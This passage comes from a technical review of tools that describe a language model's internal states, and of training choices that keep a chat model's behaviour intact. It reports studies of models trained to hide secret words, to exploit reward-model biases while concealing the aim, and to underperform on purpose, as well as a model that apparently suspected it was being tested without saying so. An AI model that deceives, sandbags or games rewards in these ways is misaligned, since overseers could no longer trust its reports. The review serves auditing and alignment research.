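A direct test would use pairs of full replies that are equally good but stress different values. If a user asks whether to take a job abroad, for instance, one reply could stress independence and the other family ties. If reward models trained on the same data from different starting models consistently ranked such pairs differently, the one-word result would apply to ordinary use.

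The answer would matter for the chat models that developers train with these rewards. Malik and colleagues found that this training worked much worse when the reward model and the chat model came from different lineages. Developers therefore have a reason to build both from the same lineage, but a reward model that shares the chat model's leanings is unlikely to correct those leanings.

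## What is left in models trained to describe a model's internal states?

A reward model's inherited traits show only in its scores, but chat models fine-tuned to describe a model's internal states still write ordinary sentences. These tools usually start from the same weights as the model they examine, called the target. They keep the original model's fluency and much of its knowledge, sometimes including facts that the target conceals. Their training also leaves habits, one of which can stop a tool from answering the question in its prompt. Evaluations so far mostly measure how accurately the tools report, so they show little about whether the tools still refuse dangerous requests or follow an unfamiliar format.

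| Tool | Input | What the developer trains | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations from the target, plus a question | An adapter on a copy of the target | An answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation from the target | Two copies of the target, one to turn the activation into text and one to turn the text back | A description in a few short paragraphs |
| Introspection adapter | An ordinary question | One adapter that works on many fine-tuned versions of a model | The model's account of its own trained behaviour |

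### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained chat models to answer any question about a set of activations. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder characters, and a question such as whether the text was positive. Early in the oracle's network, the method adds one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

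$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector from the target. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle receives only the direction of $v_i$.

The team trained LoRA adapters on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the system prompt the target had been following, and in others it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations came from. This last task needs no human labels.

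Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original chat model, then used them without further training on fine-tuned copies that held hidden information. In a test based on the game Taboo, the copies gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle found it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind, though prompting the copy in the right way worked better than either. In a third test, the copy had learned facts about 100 invented people and its prompt contained only a name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

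Most of the Taboo answers were therefore wrong. The oracles answer even when they have little evidence, because their training never taught them to express doubt. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that how often twenty sampled answers agreed was the best guide to the reliability of free-text answers. Many answers are also too vague to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of responses to 77 test questions were generic, such as a statement that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data and the way the oracle receives activations. These changes made the oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

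### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle is useful only to an investigator who knows what to ask, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds the NLA from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ in place of a word vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and outputs $\hat h$, an estimate of the original activation.

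Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the team began with a supervised warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both parts on these summaries. Reinforcement learning followed. The verbalizer earned more reward the closer $\hat h$ came to $h$, while the reconstructor learned to make better predictions from the verbalizer's descriptions. A KL penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to what it had learned in the warm start. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

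$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model wrote in it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. These descriptions led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

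The NLA's descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion in its answers. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an internal state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model believed it was in a test.

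Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter needs no access to activations. A developer attaches it to a fine-tuned model, asks whether the model has any unusual habits, and reads the answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, first made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behaviour. One added errors when asked to fix spelling, for example, and another played down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter $A$ across these models with the loss

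$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x),$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the frozen adapter that gives it behaviour $i$, $x$ is a general question about its habits and $y$ is a true description of that behaviour. Because $A$ is the same for every model, it can't store one fixed answer and has to draw on whatever differs between them. A second stage used DPO on models held out from the first, to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

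The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit them. An automated investigator could submit ten guesses per model, and one had to be correct. With the adapter, it identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter worked on some models that were very unlike its training examples. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. After another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, they revealed the missing refusals 57.8% of the time. On a model with 52 quirks that all served the hidden aim of pleasing a reward model, the adapter brought out 16 of the quirks, compared with two without it, but never the aim itself.

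The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to report the behaviours it was trained to describe even in models that don't have them. It reported underperformance in 33.0% of responses for two models that deliberately underperformed, but also in 15.8% of responses for comparable models that did not.

### Habits left by earlier training

After reinforcement learning, NLA verbalizers still wrote short paragraphs with bold topic headings, like the Claude summaries used for their warm start. This style comes from the summaries, so it isn't evidence that the target model's assistant persona survived.

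Reinforcement learning does remove some habits. In an independent experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, then dropped it completely within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement-learning steps. The sentence took up space in a length-limited description without helping to reconstruct the activation. A habit that interferes little with reconstruction, such as a heading style, is more likely to survive.

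Another inherited habit interferes with instruction following. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles in two stages, first to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens that came before an activation, then to answer questions. Oracles trained on two or three million sequences in the first stage output attempts at the earlier text instead of answering the question, though only on one evaluation. The nutrition models that assigned carbohydrates to a greeting failed in much the same way. The second stage used a single narrow set of questions, so training on a broader set might have prevented the failure.

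The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released may have a milder form of this habit. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes much of their apparent success to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near an activation and paraphrases them. Such an answer can be correct without revealing anything that isn't already in the transcript.

### What a copy of the target can reveal

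A describing model that starts as a copy of the target has a clear advantage, because its weights can already use the target's activations. It may also contain information that the target withholds. Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. That version's training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

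Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from this model and trained it on general text with none of the invented documents. As training went on, its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study. Automated auditors that could only talk to the target and read the NLA's descriptions were able to find the root cause of the misalignment.

The descriptions may have drawn this knowledge from the activations or from the verbalizer's own weights, which had been trained on the same documents. NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered. A cleaner test would start an NLA from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and give it the misaligned model's activations.

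A tool can sometimes reveal a secret that its own weights don't contain. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were trained without any fine-tuned models, yet recovered some of what fine-tuning had added. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise reused natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model. The NLA's descriptions of the difference between the two models' activations revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

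An assistant can also fail to report information in its activations for less suspicious reasons. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an NLA would add less for a model like that.

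### Shared errors and confident invention

Because the describing model starts as a copy of the target model, its descriptions are poor independent evidence. If the target confuses two similar drugs, the copy may well confuse them too, and its description would look like confirmation. A reward model poses a similar risk when it shares the biases of the chat model it is supposed to correct.

A copy can also reason for itself. In Anthropic's example, a target has noticed several things about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where users come from might draw that conclusion and report it as the target's. In the worst case, the oracle invents a plausible story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one of their oracles activations from an exchange about bypassing electronic locks, and it explained the target's answer with an unrelated theory about memorable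 brand names. They think asking the oracle a question adds to this risk, because the question gives it something to build a story around.

### Could a tool inherit the motive to hide something?

If a model conceals a goal, a tool made from its weights might conceal the goal too. The Haiku result is evidence against this as a general rule, because that NLA started from a model trained to conceal its aim and still named the Oxford study. But this is one case, and the target model had learned to conceal its aim in conversation, which is very different from describing a vector.

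In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) report a result that seems to point the other way. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on each version's activations. This training made an oracle worse at naming the word hidden by its own target, the version it was trained on. The table shows how often oracles gave the exact word for targets that offered hints and had trained only on Taboo data.

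| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The gap was smaller for targets that had learned to refuse outright, which were harder for all the oracles to read. The information was still present, since a simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's internal activations. Switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in its answers. The failing oracles also tended to be confident in their wrong answers, so checking for low confidence would not have revealed the failures.

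*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes every oracle as an adapter on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, with only the activations differing. The oracles therefore did not inherit weights from a model that hid the word, and the experiment doesn't establish an online summary's conclusion that the training preserves the target's tendency to hide it. A simpler explanation is that a trace of the word was present throughout training, whatever the question, and the oracle learned to ignore it.

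Shenoy and colleagues found something similar with introspection adapters. The adapter reported a hidden behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when the behaviour entered the model after the adapter's training, but only 8% to 10% of the time when it had been present throughout that training. Both results suggest that a tool can miss whatever stayed constant during its training, even without a motive to conceal it. This is as bad for an auditor as deliberate concealment, because the tool still misses what the auditor wants to find.

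### Does rebuilding activations reward honesty?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA may report honestly even if its target would not. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. If the activation contains a hidden belief, omitting that belief should make the reconstruction less accurate and lower the reward. Training should therefore gradually remove any inherited habit of concealment. Some of their evidence fits this argument, since deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

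A description can be useful to the reconstructor without being true. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for texts about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to read "cat" as "dog", the pair could perform very well even though the descriptions were wrong. Šekrst and Geld make this objection in general terms, arguing that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who developed a similar tool independently. His tool's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he didn't take this as evidence that the descriptions were good.

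The researchers who added the Carthage sentence also tested this possibility directly. They trained one NLA normally and another on warm-start summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what share of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Measure | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
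| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful, but it made the normal one much less truthful. If the reward strongly favoured true descriptions, both should have become more truthful.

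This was a small, older model with a fifth of the usual number of training documents, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate. About 64% of that NLA's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true, even though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. The false NLA's descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of its reconstruction score. The experiment measured false statements about a text, not concealment of a belief, but it still shows that a high reconstruction score doesn't mean the descriptions are true.

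The argument for honesty therefore holds only in a weaker form. The reward discourages the verbalizer from leaving out information that the reconstructor needs, but it doesn't require the verbalizer to express that information in a way human readers would understand correctly. Information that contributes little to the reconstruction may disappear. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods of solving math problems, while the reconstruction kept improving. Directly rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

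### Does an introspection adapter change the persona?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter brings out an ability the model already has, and suggest that it switches the model into an "introspection mode". In tests on Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as with no adapter. Since steering with a single vector can also change a model's persona, the adapter might work by making the model play a more confessional character.

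A small exploratory study tested this idea in August 2026, using the released adapter for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the role vectors from the work on the Assistant Axis. Steering along the axis didn't help the model report its trained behaviours. Steering towards the role of a spy, with no adapter attached, matched and sometimes exceeded the adapter's detection rate. This was surprising because the researchers had chosen the spy role expecting it to make the model more secretive.

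An equal detection rate doesn't show that the two methods work the same way. A role that makes the model talk more about its own style would also produce more correct reports, probably along with more false ones. The study used only some of the available fine-tuned models, so even the match between the two rates may not hold in a larger test.

The study found no clear change in the values the model expressed with the adapter attached. Its answers to controversial questions still resembled the ordinary assistant's, while steering towards the spy occasionally produced odd answers. This limited evidence suggests that the adapter makes the model more willing to describe its behaviour without giving it a different character.

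However, the reports were easy to manipulate. When the researchers wrote a misleading opening for the model's answer and let it continue, correct reports became rare. Even a neutral opening led the original model, which had no implanted behaviour, to claim it had one. It did this without the adapter too, so this weakness may come from the underlying chat model.

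## Which training choices decide how much is left?

How much of the assistant's original behavior remains depends largely on what the developer holds fixed during training. Replay keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the originals, LoRA freezes the original weights, and some designs add the new task without changing the chat model. For small models learning new facts, the best-tested remedy is to replay the original model's own answers.

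### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi and colleagues measured the damage from training on short answers in order to test a remedy for it. Before fine-tuning, they had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions, which covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, half of every batch came from these saved answers, and the loss was

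$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss on the new facts. In the second, $r$ is a general instruction, $z$ is the original model's saved $T$-token answer, $p_0$ is the frozen original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25.

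Models trained with this loss declined by an average of 2.4 points on five general benchmarks, instead of 28.1, and learned the new facts just as well. When asked again for the lowercase letter about voting, SmolLM3-3B wrote 195 words, all in lowercase.

The choice of prompts determines which behaviour the penalty directly protects. At each position in the saved answers, the penalty's gradient with respect to the model's token scores is $p_\theta - p_0$. If the original model would open a letter with "dear" 70% of the time and the model in training would do so 20% of the time, the penalty raises the score of "dear".

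Shi and colleagues tested this by computing the extra loss on different texts. The figures are averages over the same six combinations of model and subject.

| Text the extra loss applied to | IFEval change | Average decline, five benchmarks | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The training answers about the new facts | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
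| Text the model generated with no prompt or chat template | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions with a public dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers, one token per position | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers, full distributions | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The second row understates what a penalty on the training answers could do, because those answers are short and the penalty covered only about a tenth as many positions as it did on the model's own answers. Comparing unprompted text with the model's own answers is fairer because both used the same number of tokens, and this comparison suggests that the chat setting itself matters.

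It also mattered who wrote the replayed answers. Replaying the dataset's answers lowered SmolLM3-3B's MMLU score by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other. The results in the last two rows are close, so a developer can get most of the benefit by saving the original model's answers as text and mixing them into ordinary SFT, without comparing full distributions.

With a heavier penalty ($\lambda = 4$), Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less but lost a quarter of what it had learned about the new facts. The replayed instructions resembled those in the benchmarks, and the team didn't test refusals. A developer who wants to keep refusals should probably also replay requests that the original model declines.

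*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) provides some evidence from a much larger model, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, which was trained further to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer terminal. About 22% of the examples were replay, either generated by the original model or taken from its earlier training data. The IFEval score rose from 79.9% to 81.0% with reasoning switched off and stayed at 90.2% with it on.

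These results don't show how much the replay contributed. LoRA, the low learning rate and the broad training mixture could also have contributed, and the report gives no 120-billion-parameter run without replay. The project does show that a developer can deliberately change part of the persona while keeping instruction following. Drayson added 2,000 examples in which the model gives its new name and maker. He generated them by having the original model answer questions with the new identity in its system prompt, then removed that prompt from the training data.

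### LoRA against full training

In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, LoRA halved the forgetting compared with full training but cut the learning by two thirds. For each point gained on the new facts, the models lost 2.7 points on the general benchmarks with LoRA and 1.8 with full training. On those figures, LoRA preserved more because it changed the models less, and was less efficient for learning the facts.

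*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that training small adapters on code and mathematics usually taught a model less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of its earlier performance. This description follows the summary in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026).

The trade-off nearly disappears when LoRA training runs long enough or uses strong enough settings. Prashant and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each method its best score on the new task. For Qwen3-4B, LoRA scored 82.3% on questions about invented authors and full training scored 83.5%, with almost the same IFEval losses (9.1 and 9.4 points). Llama-3-8B lost somewhat less on IFEval with LoRA (15.7 points) than with full training (21.7). LoRA's one certain advantage is that the developer can remove the adapter.

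A small adapter can even be riskier for the model's character. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and asked it unrelated questions. With the smallest adapter (rank 1), 10.4% of all its answers were misaligned. The rate fell as the adapter grew, to 1.3% at rank 64, and was 0.3% with full training. They suggest that a small adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill separately, so training uses a bad persona the model already contains.

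The pattern is not general. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions had low rates of misaligned answers at every rank. Full training on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, and full training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. So a developer can't rely on either method to protect a model's character.

### Training on the model's own outputs

SFT trains a model towards answers from an outside source, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Because poor training settings can exaggerate the damage from SFT, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning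 the new skill and keeping earlier abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, including IFEval, hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell further and further with SFT.

The reinforcement-learning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $A(x,y)$ is positive for answers that earn more reward than average and negative for those that earn less. Reinforcement learning therefore differs from SFT both in where the answers come from and in its use of wrong answers. To separate these, the team ran two further methods on the science task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. The other added wrong answers to outside data, and it forgot about as much as SFT.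 The source of the answers was what mattered.

Two ways of training a model can make it equally accurate but change it by different amounts. Suppose a model judging a harmful post writes "unsafe" 50% of the time, "violation" 10% and "safe" 40%, and both "unsafe" and "violation" count as correct. If training keeps only the model's correct answers, it ends up writing "unsafe" 83% of the time and "violation" 17%. Its KL divergence from the original model is then $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. If every training label is "violation", the model becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model.

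They also found that this distance, measured on the new task alone, predicts forgetting on old tasks. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classifying network, where none of their measures of weight change explained more than 58%. In language models it explained 71%. The best predictor measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the proof, though both directions worked well in the small network. When they trained the small network by SFT on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from ending near the original model, which carefully chosen SFT data can also achieve.

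A KL penalty on the new task doesn't necessarily preserve instruction following. Shi and colleagues applied one to their training answers, and IFEval scores still fell by 43 points. Their models had to learn facts they didn't know, so there may have been no correct solution close to the original model. Missing knowledge also limits reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

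On-policy training (training on the model's own outputs) should help less when a classifier may write only one fixed label, because there is little choice among correct outputs. It can help more when the model reasons before its verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool trained with reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why the model kept so much of the assistant's behavior.

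### Adjusting the learning rate

Prashant and colleagues left the data and the loss alone and changed only the size of each training step. For plain gradient descent, they prove that the rise in loss on old tasks at step $i$ is at most

$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the current training loss and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A fixed learning rate allows the most damage early on, when the new material is still unfamiliar and the loss is high. Their schedule, FINCH, sets $\eta_i$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}$, up to a cap. The learning rate at a loss of 4 is then half what it is at a loss of 1.

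Summed over six combinations of model and task, the average benchmark loss was 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. When FINCH was used to train on the questions about invented authors, IFEval rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B and stayed the same for Llama-3-8B, and both models learned the task about as well as with SFT. A small fixed learning rate also protected Qwen3-4B, but the model answered only 65.8% of the new questions correctly, compared with 83.3% under FINCH.

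The proof gives only an upper limit, and the experiments used a different optimiser and no model above 8 billion parameters. On a simple labelling task, the loss may soon approach zero, and FINCH would then train at its maximum learning rate. Luo and colleagues found that random drift in the weights slowly erases hidden abilities, and does so faster at higher learning rates, so stopping early would still matter.

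Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights does not reliably reverse these losses. It recovered most of them in Abro and Tahir's experiments, but when Prashant and colleagues tried it, IFEval fell by 37.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 50.0 for Llama-3-8B, far more than with ordinary SFT.

### Leaving the chat model unchanged

A developer who needs only a score or a label can read it from a frozen chat model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic did this to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained their detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful.

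The cheapest detectors were linear probes. One scored the activations at each token and kept a running average,

$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the score at token $t$. The highest value of $m_t$ became the score for the prompt. A plain average over the whole prompt worked worse, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text.

Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model's last layer, which branches off from the original and outputs "harmful" or "not". This slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needed about 25% as much computation as the chat model. The better probes performed between separate classifiers that needed 2% and 9% as much computation as the chat model. Retraining as many as 16 layers wasn't clearly better than retraining one. They didn't test the detectors against attackers who were trying to fool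 them, and warn that probes could be weaker against such attackers.

These detectors leave the chat model unchanged, but they can't explain their verdicts, and changing the policy generally means retraining them. A model with an adapter that is active only during the auxiliary task can still write text. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained such an adapter to review a chat model's answers. The chat model replies with the adapter off. The system then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction about what to look for, and the adapted model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The system deletes the review before the conversation continues, so it can't influence later replies.

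They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented reward-model biases and never admit it. The model never reported the behaviour with the adapter off. With it on, the reviews correctly sorted 96% of a balanced set of affected and clean answers, compared with 72% when an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reviewed the same answers. An adapter trained without any topics related to reward hacking did equally well, so the reviewing skill extends to at least some topics left out of training. However, the adapted model was poor at spotting made-up statistics without specific training.

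When an ordinary adapter is switched on partway through a conversation, the model has to process the whole conversation again. The intermediate results it stored for each earlier token, called keys and values, were computed without the adapter. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids this by applying the adapter only to tokens that come after the switch. With $T_{\text{cache}}$ stored tokens and $T_{\text{new}}$ new ones, the number of operations before the first output token then grows with $T_{\text{cache}}T_{\text{new}}$ instead of $(T_{\text{cache}}+T_{\text{new}})^2$. For 10,000 stored tokens and 20 new ones, that is 200,000 instead of about 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

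Several such adapters can also share one stored conversation. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds this sharing to vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM normally tags stored results with the adapter that produced them, which prevents other adapters from using them. The new version omits the tag for text that comes before the adapter is switched on.

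Restricting the adapter this way may reduce accuracy. When Dietz and colleagues did so, accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%, although they trained each version only once. A switchable adapter also protects only the chat model. The reviewer runs with the adapter on, so it is a narrowly fine-tuned model and may follow instructions less well than the original.

### Defences against unwanted character change

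The methods so far aim mainly to preserve abilities. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to stop harmful training data from changing a model's character more broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, using these defences:

- A KL penalty kept the model close to the original on the training examples.
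- Steering added an "evil" persona direction to the activations during training. Since the added vector already supplies the bad trait, the weights have less reason to learn it, and the vector is gone when people use the model.
- Inoculation prompting used a system prompt during training that described the model as evil and malicious. The prompt accounts for the bad answers, so the model has less reason to adopt them as its default.
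- Interleaving mixed in harmless instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the training data.

They also improved interleaving by choosing the examples. They scored each candidate by

$$s = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where the two losses come from deliberately misaligned models and from the original, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that the original finds much more natural than the misaligned models do. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the team filtered them out.

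The table shows how well each defence worked and what side effects it had. The first two columns are averages over the four harmful datasets, calculated from the published scores. The third is accuracy on algebra problems in which the usual operators had swapped meanings, and the last is accuracy on school mathematics after reinforcement learning with a smaller model.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Swapped operators | Mathematics |
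|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Steering towards "evil" | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, chosen examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | Not tested |

A fall in the second column means the defence also blocked some of what the model was meant to learn, which matters to a researcher deliberately building a flawed model. For most auxiliary models, the drawbacks in the last two columns are more relevant.

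The swapped-operator task required answers that the original model would almost never give, and the KL penalty stopped the model from learning it at all. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. Reinforcement learning failed with steering, which left the smaller model below the 66.3% it scored without any training. Interleaving chosen examples had the best overall balance, although about 13% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty. Apart from the mathematics column, each score comes from a single run.

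The KL penalty worked well in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, although a similar penalty hardly protected instruction following in those by Shi and colleagues. Three of the four datasets Kaczér and colleagues used consisted of written advice, so the penalty applied to text that resembles ordinary assistant replies. Short factual answers contain much less of that text. Kaczér and colleagues didn't run IFEval, so their results don't show whether any of these defences preserves instruction following.

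Inoculation may work better in larger models or with a different explanation. Drake and Eberstadt told Qwen2.5-32B during training that the insecure code was for a legitimate security exercise, much like the security-course control that Betley and colleagues used. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 4.75% to zero. The share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%, so the prompt suppressed much of the narrow behaviour too.

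They then removed the persona direction from the activations at every training step. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The trained habit of writing insecure code changed little (8.0% of code was insecure, against 10.4%). This is a better result than in Nadaf's similar experiment, where the model lost the trained behaviour completely, but it comes from one training run.

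Steering a model away from the bad persona's direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this throughout the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. Steering in random directions caused no increase. Training apparently compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained after the steering stopped.

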